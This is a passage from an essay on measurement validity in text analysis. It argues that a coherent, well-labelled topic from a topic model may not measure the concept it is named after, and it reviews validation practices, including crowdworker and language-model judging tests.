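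Researchers often use a measure as the outcome in a regression, for example to estimate how much attention differs between parties. A regression with party as the explanatory variable compares average scores, so ranking the senators correctly isn't enough. A given difference in scores also has to represent the same difference in attention everywhere on the scale. *EGAP's 10 Things to Know About Measurement in Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, describes a valid measurement as one in which variation in the indicator closely approximates variation in the concept.

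Jacobs and Wallach mention two ways to get from a person's income, i, to their socioeconomic status, s. One is s = i and the other is i = 4s². Take two invented groups of two people, with incomes in thousands of dollars:

| | Incomes | Average status if s = i | Status if i = 4s² | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 16 and 100 | 58 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 |
| Group Q | 49 and 64 | 56.5 | 3.5 and 4 | 3.75 |

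Both formulas rank the four people in the same order, but they give different answers about which group has the higher average status. Deciding which formula is right requires a theory of what status is and how it relates to income, because we can't tell from the incomes alone.

A topic share at least has a natural unit, since 0.04 should mean twice as much text as 0.02. But for senators A and B, scores of 0.07 and 0.02 both stood for 8 percent of the text. If one party's senators mostly talked like A and the other's like B, the regression would show a false difference in attention. Similar mistakes seem to be common with automatic text measures. Dell and Rambachan cite a replication of 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science studies, in which labels from state-of-the-art language models led to incorrect conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses.

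### Three accounts of what validity is

So far validity has meant that scores "reflect" a construct, and theorists disagree about what that involves.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with each other, and at least some must connect constructs with things people can observe. A test measures a construct if its scores behave as the network predicts.

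In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl would then be fairly confident that X measures anxiety proneness, provided the current theory of anxiety fits the whole pattern.

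Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, and they showed how to set rough limits. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves at most 84 percent that does. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then 0.60², or 36 percent, is a tentative lower limit.

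A weakness of this approach is that a failed prediction doesn't show what is wrong. The problem could be the test, the measure it was supposed to agree with, or the theory.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane applied validity to the interpretation and use of test scores rather than to the test itself. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes their view as concerned with whether evidence and background assumptions justify a particular interpretation or use. On this view, the same topic shares could be good enough for choosing which speeches to read, but not for reporting that one senator cares more about abortion than another. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the scores as part of validity. Critics reply that validity then covers so much that it is hard to say where anyone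 has established it. Freiesleben adds that the approach offers little help in working out what a construct is, and that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant, and researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores. For the senators, this would mean showing that changes in a senator's attention to reproductive rights change the topic share. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, points out that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that unobservable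 things in good theories exist.

Freiesleben compares the three accounts to decide how to test whether language models can reason, and he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than just behave as if it did. Research on models' internal mechanisms might answer this, but he considers its support for the causal account fragmentary, because most results concern narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Borsboom and colleagues object that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that if causal structures exist, they should produce systematic correlations, so a measure that lacks the expected ones is questionable on either account. This is a fair reason to collect correlations, but it doesn't show that they can replace causal evidence.

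### How much interpretability contributes

A judge in a word-intrusion test sees a topic's top words but not the senators' scores. If the words fit together, the label looks plausible, which is face validity at most. The words also give some evidence of content validity, because a reader can notice ones that don't belong, but the list doesn't show that senator B's speeches on contraception ended up in a different topic. Tests of written descriptions of latents go somewhat further because they include passages where the latent is inactive, but that is still evidence about content.

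In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a researcher can propose a construct from a readable topic but still has to test its relations to votes, events and other measures. In Messick and Kane's terms, the topic's readability helps justify the interpretation "this topic is about abortion" but does little to support the conclusion that A gives the subject more attention than B. Dell and Rambachan likewise think that interpretations of patterns found by an algorithm need their own validation, which can include checking what the patterns correlate with, what they predict and what they are distinct from.

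On Borsboom's account, a topic's readability does not establish that it is a valid measure. Although the topic was readable, the scores of A and B differed because of their vocabulary, not their attention.

A measure can also be valid without looking like what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the expansion of a column of mercury has no face validity as a measure of hotness. People came to trust thermometers because the readings agreed roughly with touch, different observers got the same result, and the melting point of a given material hardly varied. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why thermometers worked. Jacobs and Wallach consider face validity a prerequisite, but they mean that the measurements should be plausible. Mercury met that standard because it rose higher in things that felt hotter, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. By the same standard,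 a researcher should check whether a topic's ranking of the senators is plausible before looking at its list of words.

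## Why a coherent topic may not measure the concept it is named after

Ying and colleagues fitted a model with 100 topics to 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. The ten most probable words in one topic were "health", "care", "access", "affordable", "services", "coverage", "healthcare", "medicaid", "mental" and "medicare". These words belong together, and most people would call the topic healthcare.

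The researchers read 50 representative posts for each topic before naming it, and they called this one "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". Research assistants who saw only lists of the topic's typical words called it "Planned Parenthood", after the organization whose clinics provide abortion and contraception. Suppose women in the Senate devote a larger share of their posts to this topic than men do. Depending on the topic's name, the finding is that women talk more about healthcare or that they talk more about reproductive rights. Ying and colleagues point out that these findings have very different implications. A finding about reproductive rights would matter to research on whether female politicians speak up for women, but one about healthcare might have little to do with that question.

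Put in steps, the case against taking such a name at face value is:

1. The fitting procedure rewards the prediction of words. It doesn't reward a match with any construct.
2. The researcher chooses the label after the fit, from a few top words or documents.
3. More than one label fits those words or documents.
4. Other reasonable settings would have produced other topics.
5. So a topic's coherence leaves open which concept, if any, its topic share tracks.

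The premises differ in strength, and the conclusion doesn't need all of them.

### What the fitting procedure rewards

Premise 1 follows from how LDA works. Ying and colleagues describe the assumptions behind topic models as conveniences that nobody has to believe are true of the world.

A topic that predicts words well often lines up with a subject, because people who write about a subject use its vocabulary. But text has other regularities, and a topic can reflect those instead. Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018), in *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, fitted LDA to 6,638 short descriptions that British universities had written for a national assessment to show how their research had affected society. With eight topics, they could easily recognize medicine, education, industry and a few others. The top word stems of another topic were "thi", "work", "studi", "intern" and "case". They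 called it "textual" because it seems to reflect how people write such descriptions, whatever the research is about.

*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* directly compares topics with subject labels that people had assigned to 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress. Each summary had one of 114 detailed labels. The researchers assigned every bill to its largest topic and calculated the proportion of bills that had the most common label in their topic. They also calculated the proportion of bills that were in the most common topic for their label, and took the harmonic mean of the two proportions. A perfect match would score 1. With 100 topics, LDA scored 0.43, and four neural topic models scored between 0.29 and 0.40.

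Given these scores, a researcher who wanted to measure attention to one of the 114 subjects couldn't assume that some topic would match it. The scores don't show that the topics were bad, because there are other sensible ways to sort bills and a bill may belong to several topics.

Small subjects are probably most at risk. If only a few posts in a hundred concern reproductive rights, giving them a separate topic improves the model's predictions for only those few posts. The fit may improve more if the model splits a larger subject, in which case posts on reproductive rights end up in whichever topic has the most similar vocabulary.

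### Names that come after the fit

Premise 2 describes normal practice, and a name chosen after seeing the top words can be accurate. But those words then provide little evidence that it is, because a name picked to suit them will suit them whether or not the topic measures the concept. They would be better evidence if the researcher had predicted in advance that a topic on reproductive rights would appear with certain words in it, since that prediction could have failed.

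Hecking and Leydesdorff argue that words are so flexible that people can almost always find an interpretation for a group of them. This is a little too strong, because judges in intruder tests fail on some topics. But even when judges do spot the intruder, their success doesn't show which interpretation of the topic is right.

A topic model usually appears in only one paper, where the same people fit it, name its topics, check them and draw the conclusions. The next paper uses a different model with different topics, so mistakes in the first are less likely to come to light. Ying and colleagues contrast this with NOMINATE, a method for estimating legislators' ideology from their votes. Its inventors and others tested it extensively before it came into wide use, and thousands of studies have since relied on it.

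The Senate posts offer several more examples for premise 3. The assistants who worked from words alone gave the name "Healthcare" to the topic that the researchers named "Obamacare/Tax Policy", so somebody looking for a measure of attention to healthcare would have had two candidates. "Equal Pay for Women" became "Working Class", and "Student Loan/Debt" became "Economy". A reader would probably have accepted each of the names based on words alone.

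Researchers should read the documents, which is how Ying and colleagues came to put both subjects in the name of the healthcare topic. The double name is more accurate than either half, but because the topic covers both subjects, its share doesn't measure attention to reproductive rights alone. Anyone who needs that number has to get it another way.

### A gap that isn't there

An invented example shows how much the choice of name can matter. Suppose female senators write 1,000 posts in total, and male senators also write 1,000. For simplicity, each post belongs to only one topic, so a group's topic share is the percentage of its posts in that topic.

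| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on reproductive rights | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) | 0 points |
| Posts on general healthcare | 160 (16%) | 100 (10%) | 6 points |
| Posts in a topic that catches both | 200 (20%) | 140 (14%) | 6 points |

The last row is correct if the researcher names the topic "healthcare and reproductive rights". If the researcher calls it "healthcare" and means only general healthcare, both percentages are four points too high, but the gap between women and men is still correct. If the researcher calls it "reproductive rights", the table shows a six-point gap when the true gap is zero.

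The top words would not reveal the problem. Of the 340 posts in the topic, 260 are about general healthcare, so the list would probably begin with words like "health", "care" and "coverage", with "women" and "clinic" lower down. This list is coherent, and the topic would probably pass an intruder test.

A significance test wouldn't help either. If we treat the posts as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 2.7 to 9.3 points. A larger collection with the same proportions would narrow the interval around six points, which is the wrong gap for reproductive rights.

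More generally, let the topic catch a fraction a of the posts on reproductive rights and a fraction b of those on general healthcare, with the same fractions for women and men. The measured gap, in percentage points, is

gap = a × (4 − 4) + b × (16 − 10) = 6b

So the measured gap depends entirely on how much general healthcare the topic includes. If it includes half, the gap is three points, and the list of top words might look much the same.

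The error can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose women and men each write 1,000 posts. Women write 80 on reproductive rights and 120 on general healthcare, while men write 40 and 160. A topic that combines both subjects contains 20 percent of each group's posts, so the four-point gap in attention to reproductive rights disappears.

Reading posts may not reveal the problem. In the original example, about 12 of 50 posts drawn at random from the topic would concern reproductive rights, so an attentive reader would notice the mixture. But many researchers read the posts with the highest topic shares, and those might all be of one kind. Even a reader who noticed the mixture would have to notice that it differs between women and men. Posts on reproductive rights are 20 percent of the women's posts in the topic and 29 percent of the men's, a difference that is hard to see without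 counting each group's posts separately.

Hecking and Leydesdorff describe what may be a similar case in research policy. The US National Science Foundation experimented with a thousand-topic model fitted to about 170,000 research grants. A 2014 evaluation found that the model classified 89 percent of the grants from the foundation's social and behavioral science directorate as interdisciplinary. Leydesdorff and a colleague later asked whether the model had produced this result by mixing the vocabularies of different disciplines. They raised this only as a question, but 89 percent is suspiciously high, and a reader can't tell from the topics' top words whether the model did this.

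### Other settings, other topics

Premise 4 concerns choices that a researcher makes before seeing any topics. Some of these are preprocessing choices, which determine what counts as a word. The researcher can remove punctuation, numbers, very common words and very rare ones, convert capitals to lower case, reduce words to their stems, and add two-word phrases such as "planned parenthood" to the vocabulary. These seven yes-or-no decisions give 2⁷, or 128, possible versions of the same collection.

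Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that such decisions profoundly affect the results of models fitted to real data. They also argue that theory is usually too vague to determine which version is right. This seems correct for the senators, since no theory of how women represent women implies anything about whether to delete numbers. Their remedy is a statistical procedure, with software, that estimates how sensitive the findings from a particular collection are likely to be to these decisions. It can warn the researcher, but it can't show which version to use.

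The starting point of the search matters too, because the search can stop at a local mode, a solution that no small step improves although a better one may exist elsewhere. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem for topic models. One good remedy is to calculate the starting point from the data instead of drawing it at random. The standard software for structural topic models, the kind fitted to the Senate posts, does this. Two researchers with the same data and settings can then get the same topics. This improves reliability, but the chosen solution may not be the only reasonable one.

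*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* has the most systematic evidence on settings. It compared LDA with four neural topic models on the congressional bills and on 14,000 Wikipedia articles, using two vocabulary sizes and four numbers of topics, for 16 combinations in all. For each combination, the study fitted every model ten times, each time drawing the other settings at random from ranges in earlier work. It then matched the topics from each pair of runs as closely as possible and measured the distance between the matched topics' word rankings. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and close to 1 for rankings with almost nothing in common, and differences near the top of the rankings count most.

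LDA's average distances ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, depending on the combination, while the neural models' ranged from 0.38 to 0.84. LDA was the most stable in all 16 cases. None of 35 recent papers that had introduced new neural topic models had compared models on this kind of stability.

In the Wikipedia articles, for example, the top words of the hurricane topic include "storm", "tropical", "hurricane" and "winds" in every LDA run that the paper prints. One neural model, D-VAE, produced a similar list in one run, but in the run furthest from it the top words included "dvorak", "southwestward" and "dissipation". (The Dvorak technique estimates a storm's strength from satellite images.) A researcher might well name both topics "hurricanes". Yet the second would probably pick up technical accounts of a storm's path and miss an article about the damage it did, so the same name would stand for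 two different measures.

Social scientists mostly use the topic shares, and these were less stable than the words. The researchers repeated the calculation with documents ranked by their share of each topic, and even LDA's distances were between 0.62 and 0.80. Some of this instability may be harmless, because documents with nearly equal shares can easily swap places at the top of a ranking, where the distance is most sensitive. Still, a stable list of top words does not guarantee that the same documents will score highest.

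Random settings are also a hard test, because they include some combinations that a careful researcher would avoid. When the settings were fixed at sensible values and only the random start changed, the neural models became more stable, but LDA was still more stable than they were in most cases.

But LDA is only relatively stable. Hecking and Leydesdorff fixed the random start, so that the same documents would always give the same topics, and then removed some of the documents. Removing 50 of the 6,638 descriptions, less than one percent, sometimes produced very different topics. They ran the same test on principal component analysis, an older technique that groups words by how their frequencies vary together across documents. Even the largest change in its results was smaller than the smallest change in LDA's. LDA's topics were still more coherent, so choosing between the methods by coherence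 would have meant choosing the less stable one.

Premise 4 adds that the researcher has many topics to choose from and that the choice may affect the result, but the argument depends on this premise less than one might expect. The six-point gap in the invented example came from a single model, and it would be just as wrong if every setting and every run had merged the two subjects in the same way. Some instability is also harmless. If twenty reasonable models all show a gap of about the same size, it hardly matters that their top words differ a little. It is therefore useful to recalculate the finding under other settings. Comparing the topics can help with this, and *TopicCheck*, by Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, provides an interactive tool for lining up topics from different runs.

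### Room for choice

Social scientists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices among defensible options that can lead to different results. Topic modeling involves many such choices. With 128 ways of preprocessing, five plausible numbers of topics and ten random starts, a researcher could fit 6,400 models to the same posts. The researcher would then still have to choose a topic and name it.

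Nobody fits all 6,400 models. But suppose a researcher expects women to write more about reproductive rights and has fitted two models to the invented posts. In the first, one topic covers both subjects and shows a gap of six points. In the second, a separate topic for reproductive rights shows no gap. The first model seems to be working because it agrees with the theory. The second seems as if it might have missed something, so the researcher tries a different number of topics. Textbooks recommend steps like these, and the researcher may never notice that the expected result influenced the choice. Ying and colleagues warn that flexibility in both fitting models and naming topics can lead researchers towards confirming their theories in this way.

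Quantitative papers often make the problem harder to see by presenting a hypothesis and then a test, even when the researcher found the measure by looking through the data. Finding measures this way is legitimate. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of the great promises of computerized text analysis and sets out a framework for using such measures to estimate causal effects.

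A researcher can guard against choosing a model because of a chance pattern in the test data by splitting the collection in two. The researcher uses the first half to fit and compare models and to choose and name a topic, then calculates the gap only once, in the second half. This does not correct a topic with the wrong name. In the invented example, the second half of the posts would show the same six-point gap, and the researcher would have more confidence in it than before.

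### Can a topic be useful without being the true one?

Some political scientists would say that critics who worry about premise 4 expect the wrong thing of a topic model. They take what they call an agnostic approach to machine learning, which holds that a collection has no true set of topics for the right settings to reveal. An archivist can sort the same letters by subject, region or the writer's occupation, and none of these orders is the correct one. These researchers judge a model by whether it helps with a particular task. *Text as Data* (2022), a book for social scientists, is organized around such tasks, including discovery, measurement and prediction.

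This reply accepts premise 1 and makes premise 4 less damaging. If there is no true set of topics, we should expect different settings to produce different topics, but that doesn't mean none of them can measure anything. In the invented example, a model that separates reproductive rights from general healthcare is better for one question, while a model that merges them may be better for another.

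The agnostic view doesn't rebut premises 2 and 3, so the conclusion still stands. A topic used for measurement has to track the concept it is named after, and people who take the agnostic view can't show that it does by arguing that the model is true. Ying and colleagues, who share this view of the models' assumptions, accept this and write that confidence in a topic as a measure comes from validation after the model is fitted, which places a heavy burden on the validation.

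Hecking and Leydesdorff had hoped to rebuild the topic model that the organizers of the British research assessment had commissioned. Staff at Digital Science, a company that had worked on the project, told them this would be practically impossible. The original text, code and settings were hard to recover, the random start might be unknown, and the person responsible had left. They added that "no single topic model is more correct than another", though one may suit a particular question better. The agnostic political scientists would agree that no model is more correct. But if several models are acceptable and nobody can reproduce the one in the published report, readers need outside evidence that it measured the concepts named in its labels.

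Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, develop a more formal version of the agnostic idea. They treat topics as a statistic, meaning a quantity calculated from the data by a fixed rule. They compare this to an ordinary regression line, which can summarize the relation between two variables even when the true relation isn't a straight line. To get a fixed rule, they require each topic to have an anchor word, which has weight in that topic and no other. A standard algorithm picks the anchors, and the best-fitting topics can then be calculated directly, with no random start. They then resample the documents many times to see how much an estimated difference between groups varies. They apply this method to Canadian beer reviews to test whether the flavors people describe differ between regions.

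Their method deals with part of premise 4, since the same data and settings always give the same topics, and the resampling gives a valid margin of error for a given set of anchors. They developed it partly because they doubt the inferences people draw from structural topic models, which depend on several layers of approximation. But the margin of error applies to the difference in the statistic, whatever the statistic measures. For the invented Senate posts, it would show how uncertain the six-point difference is, but not whether the topic measures reproductive rights.

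### Uses that make no measurement claim

The other main defense is that many people never use topics as measures. Someone exploring a collection may only want ideas about what to read next, and a misleading name does little harm if they discover the mistake while reading. Someone using topic shares to predict how legislators will vote can check the predictions against the votes, so the accuracy of the names hardly matters.

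For these uses, premises 1 to 4 may all be true and still matter little, because nobody relies on the topic share to track a named concept. Exploration can still mislead, because what a researcher discovers can depend on the settings, as premise 4 implies. The absence of a topic is therefore poor evidence that nobody in the collection discussed the subject. *Words Alone*, an essay on topic models in the humanities, raises the possibility of a placebo effect. The models may make scholars feel that they are exploring a huge library efficiently, which makes them readier to ask big questions about it. That could be good, as long as they find the answers in some other way.

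This defense probably fully covers only a minority of published uses. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* reviewed 50 randomly chosen papers from outside computer science, published between 2019 and 2022, that cited the original LDA paper. In 94 percent, the authors used a topic model to discover categories, which sounds like exploration. But in 68 percent of those papers they also named the topics, and in 64 percent of all 50 they used the topic shares to code individual documents. Coding a document comes close to claiming to measure a construct, though it isn't always such a claim.

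A researcher can also explore texts with a topic model and then measure the concept with another method. Ying and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Pan and Chen of how Chinese officials conceal complaints about corruption from their superiors. Pan and Chen used topic models to explore the texts, then switched to supervised learning, in which people label a sample of documents and a program learns to apply the same categories to the rest. Readers can then inspect the categories' definitions, and the researchers can check the program's decisions against those of human coders.

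## How topics are validated in the social sciences

Grimmer found that senators wrote more about the issues that belonged to the committees they chaired. In 2007, for example, Daniel Akaka chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee and, by Grimmer's measure, gave 36 percent of his press releases to veterans' affairs. This is a good check on the topics because anyone who follows Congress would have predicted the pattern, and the model was fitted without the committee lists. If Akaka had seemed to write mostly about fisheries, Grimmer would have had a reason to distrust the topics.

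Ying and colleagues use the term "bespoke validation" for a check designed for one study that compares a measure with what theory or outside evidence predicts. They trace the practice to Quinn and colleagues, to Grimmer, and to a 2013 guide by Grimmer and Stewart with the motto "validate, validate, validate". These researchers fitted several models and read each topic's word list and the documents most closely associated with it. Then they checked whether attention to a topic responded to outside events, agreed with other measures, and helped test interesting hypotheses. Ying and colleagues consider bespoke validation the gold standard, though it takes a lot of work.

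A bespoke check also has to separate the intended concept from related concepts. Take the invented topic that mixes posts on reproductive rights and general healthcare, and suppose a researcher has named it "reproductive rights". The chair of the Senate's health committee would probably have a high share of this topic, so the topic would pass a check like Grimmer's, but only because of the healthcare posts. A better check would use two events, such as a Supreme Court ruling on abortion and a vote on Medicaid funding. A measure of attention to reproductive rights should rise after the ruling and hardly move after the vote, whereas the mixed topic would rise after both. Nobody can write one bespoke check for everyone to use, because the researcher has to suspect that the topic might really be about healthcare to design this one.

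### What researchers report

To find out how common such checks still were, Ying and colleagues collected all 20 articles with the phrase "topic model" that three leading political science journals published between January 2018 and January 2021. A topic was an outcome variable in 13 of the articles and a predictor in 8.

Nineteen articles printed word lists for at least some topics, and more than half offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. Four reported model fit statistics, and five reported a custom check.

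Word lists can be hard to judge. In a 2018 article by Barnes and Hicks, the top word stems of a topic on the European debt crisis include "eurozone", "currenc" and "greec", which fit the subject. But they also include "year" and "last", which could belong to any topic, and "auster" and "deficit", which seem to fit two other topics in the article better.

The bespoke checks mostly covered a small part of each model. Motolinia fitted 450 topics and compared two of them with outside events. Barberá and colleagues did this for one of 46 topics, though they also built a website that shows readers words and sample documents for all 46. Ying and colleagues thought the most thorough check was by Parthasarathy and colleagues, who studied public deliberations in India and compared their topics with theoretical predictions and with survey answers from people who had observed the meetings. Checking two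 of 450 topics may be enough if the argument depends only on those two.

The review covers only the validation described in the articles, and Ying and colleagues think many researchers do more than they report. They left out authors' statements about having read the documents, because a reader can't verify them. Some of the articles used topics for prediction or exploration, where the labels matter less.

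In a later and much larger review of other fields, *Beyond standardization*, Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025) coded 789 studies relevant to the social sciences, published from 2004 to March 2022. They found mentions of 445 different ways of validating a topic model. They merged similar ones and dropped rare ones, which left 32 methods in eight groups. The table gives the six most common groups. "Applied" studies addressed a question about society, and "methods" studies were attempts to improve topic models. Some studies were both.

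| Type of validation | All studies | Applied | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing several models or settings | 61% | 37% | 78% |
| Judging the topics from the model's output alone | 54% | 77% | 38% |
| Counting errors against a reference, often human coding | 45% | 23% | 60% |
| Using the topics in a further task, such as a regression | 41% | 49% | 36% |
| Statistics such as perplexity, which is based on likelihood | 24% | 19% | 29% |
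| Comparing topics with events, theory or other outside information | 22% | 32% | 15% |

Applied studies most often validated topics by looking at the output and deciding whether it made sense. Fewer than a third compared the topics with anything outside the model, and fewer than a quarter counted errors. The use of outside information grew from about 10 percent of all studies in 2011 to nearly 25 percent a decade later.

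Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues also examined whether researchers were settling on a standard combination of methods. For each year, they calculated the entropy of the pairs of method groups that appeared together in a study. Entropy is high when many pairs are about equally common and low when a few dominate. Four equally common pairs have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four had 85 percent of the uses and the others 5 percent each, the entropy would be about 0.85 bits. Entropy should fall if the field is converging, but it stayed roughly level for a decade, even when they gave more weight to studies with more citations.

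The field probably validates its topics less than these percentages suggest. The first search found 8,878 studies, too many to code by hand, so Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues kept only those that contained a word beginning with "valid". The review therefore can't show how many researchers skip validation altogether.

### Tests that work for any topic model

Custom checks take a lot of work and are hard to summarize for readers, so Ying and colleagues designed tests that a researcher can run on almost any topic model. Workers on Mechanical Turk act as judges, and a test usually takes an afternoon and costs less than $50 per model. Some tests evaluate the coherence of topics, and others evaluate their labels.

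They tried the coherence tests on five models of the senators' Facebook posts. Three were ordinary, with 10, 50 and 100 topics. The fourth had 500, almost certainly too many for such short texts. The fifth had 10 topics, and they deliberately made it bad by stopping the fitting after one iteration. Its topics still looked reasonable at first glance, because the software calculates a good starting point from the data.

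Two of the three tests were versions of the 2009 intruder tests, which many workers found too hard. In the third, new test, a worker sees four sets of four words. Three sets come from one topic, and the fourth, the intruder, comes from another. In one example, three of the sets include words such as "court", "judge" and "jury", and the intruder includes "veterans" and "overseas". Workers see twelve words from the main topic instead of four or five, so they have more information about it. They found the intruder nearly 85 percent of the time for the 100-topic model, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. In all three tests, the unfinished model came last and the 500-topic model did worse than the 100-topic one. Ying and colleagues ran each batch of 500 tasks twice, and the two runs never differed significantly.

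They also cite, as evidence for the new test, that it ranked the five models in the same order as held-out likelihood. This is weak support, since Chang and colleagues had found that held-out likelihood is a poor guide to whether people can make sense of topics. The result for the unfinished model is more convincing because there was an independent reason to think that model was bad.

Ying and colleagues tested labels separately, using the 100-topic model. They compared their own "careful" labels, based on words and posts, with the research assistants' "cursory" labels, based on words alone. They tested ten topics on domestic policy and ten on military and foreign affairs, picking the topics that team members, working independently, had labeled most similarly.

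In one test, workers saw a post about domestic policy and four labels. Three labels belonged to the topics with the largest shares in that post, and workers had to find the one that didn't. In the other test, workers had to choose the label that best summarized the post, and the correct answer was the label for the post's largest topic. The wrong labels came either from other domestic topics or from military and foreign affairs. Random guesses would be correct 25 percent of the time in both tests.

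| Task | Wrong labels from military or foreign affairs | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the intruding label | No | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the intruding label | Yes | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Choose the best label | None of three | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Choose the best label | One of three | 81.6% | 78.8% |
| Choose the best label | Two of three | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| Choose the best label | All three | 96.4% | 91.8% |

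Workers could easily tell domestic policy from foreign policy but had more trouble telling domestic topics apart. Ying and colleagues conclude that readers should trust the finer distinctions less, and that even a score of 70 percent might be worrying, depending on how a study uses the labels. The labels they tested were also among the best, since they had picked the topics on which the team agreed, and labels for the other 80 topics would probably have done worse.

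In the second row of the table, where the intruder came from another policy area, the cursory labels did as well as the careful ones. A researcher who ran only this easy version of the test would have wrongly concluded that reading the posts was unnecessary.

Even the harder version would miss some errors that matter for measurement. Suppose the model assigns a post about contraception mainly to the topic "Obamacare/Tax Policy". The second test then treats that label as the right answer. A worker can reveal the mistake only if "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" is among the three wrong labels. If the test draws those at random from the nine other domestic labels, this happens one time in three.

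An average score also can't show whether errors are equally common in the groups being compared. To discover that the gap between women and men in the invented example is false, a researcher would have to calculate the accuracy of the "reproductive rights" label separately for women's and men's posts. This would be easy because the researcher already knows who wrote each post.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They have no ground truth to compare the results with, so they can't guarantee that a model that scores well is a good one. The workers have to be able to understand the documents, which is easier with Facebook posts than with medieval treatises. The tests also don't show whether topic shares are on a scale that makes their average meaningful. There is no pass mark either. Ying and colleagues can't say whether 61.6 percent, the 50-topic model's score on one of the older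 tests, is good or bad. A low score may only mean that the documents are difficult. They oppose a fixed threshold for publication because they expect it would cause the same problems as p-value thresholds. They do think scores should be well above chance, and they insist that the tests should supplement bespoke validation, not replace it.

### Language models as judges

Crowdworkers cost less than experts, but someone developing a new topic model may want to test hundreds of versions, which would still be expensive. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that either a person or a language model can take. The test is modeled on how social scientists code documents by hand. They read some texts, settle on a category, and then apply it to further texts.

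The judge first sees the top fifteen words and seven documents from one topic, and writes a label. Next, the judge sees seven new documents, one at a time, and rates how well each fits the label on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the topic model, the topic makes up a large share of some of these documents and a small share of others, with at least one near zero. Finally, the judge ranks the seven documents by how well they represent the labeled category.

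The score measures how closely the judge's order of the documents agrees with their order by topic share. Hoyle and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which is the number of document pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven documents make 21 pairs. If 16 are in the same order and 5 in the opposite order, τ is 11/21, or about 0.52.

This comes closer to testing a measure than checking word lists does, because it involves the topic shares that social scientists use. It can reveal faults that don't show up in a word list. For instance, LDA sometimes assigned a whole document to one topic because no other topic fit better.

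Hoyle and colleagues recruited at least four people for each of 48 topics. Half the topics came from Wikipedia articles and half from summaries of bills in the US Congress. They compared LDA with a neural topic model and with BERTopic, which clusters documents by their embeddings. LDA, the oldest of the three, matched people's judgments best. For several BERTopic topics, the correlation with those judgments was negative, so documents with higher scores tended to fit the category worse.

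People also disagreed with each other, especially about the bills. For ratings of fit on LDA's topics, Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.71 on Wikipedia and 0.31 on the bills. It was 0.80 in a pilot study with clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories, so Hoyle and colleagues believe that low agreement mostly reflects poor topics rather than a confusing task. But they had no such reference for the bills, where some of the disagreement may have come from people who don't normally read legislation.

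They then gave the same tasks to six language models. On individual documents, the larger models usually matched the other people's answers at least as well as a randomly chosen person did. The researchers also ranked the topics by how well their shares agreed with people's judgements and tried to predict this ranking. NPMI, the standard coherence score, did not predict it (correlations between −0.18 and 0.01). Scores from the larger language models did better, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.51. For comparison, a single person's scores correlated with the average of the others at 0.34 and 0.41 on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 and 0.18 on the bills, depending on the task.

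A language model can therefore replace one crowdworker in this test, but one crowdworker is a poor guide to which topics about legislation are good. Newer models may well do better than these, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but they would still have the limitation that Hoyle and colleagues list first. Disagreement between several people is one of the best signs of a bad topic, and a substitute for one person can't show it. Hoyle and colleagues averaged five answers from the same model, which is not the same as asking five people who know different things.

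The judge also writes the label, so a high score shows that the topic shares follow some category that a reader can find, which may differ from the one in the published paper. Researchers can test their own label by substituting it for the judge's. Because τ depends only on the order of the documents, this test can't check the scale of the topic shares either.

### Common standards or a check for each purpose

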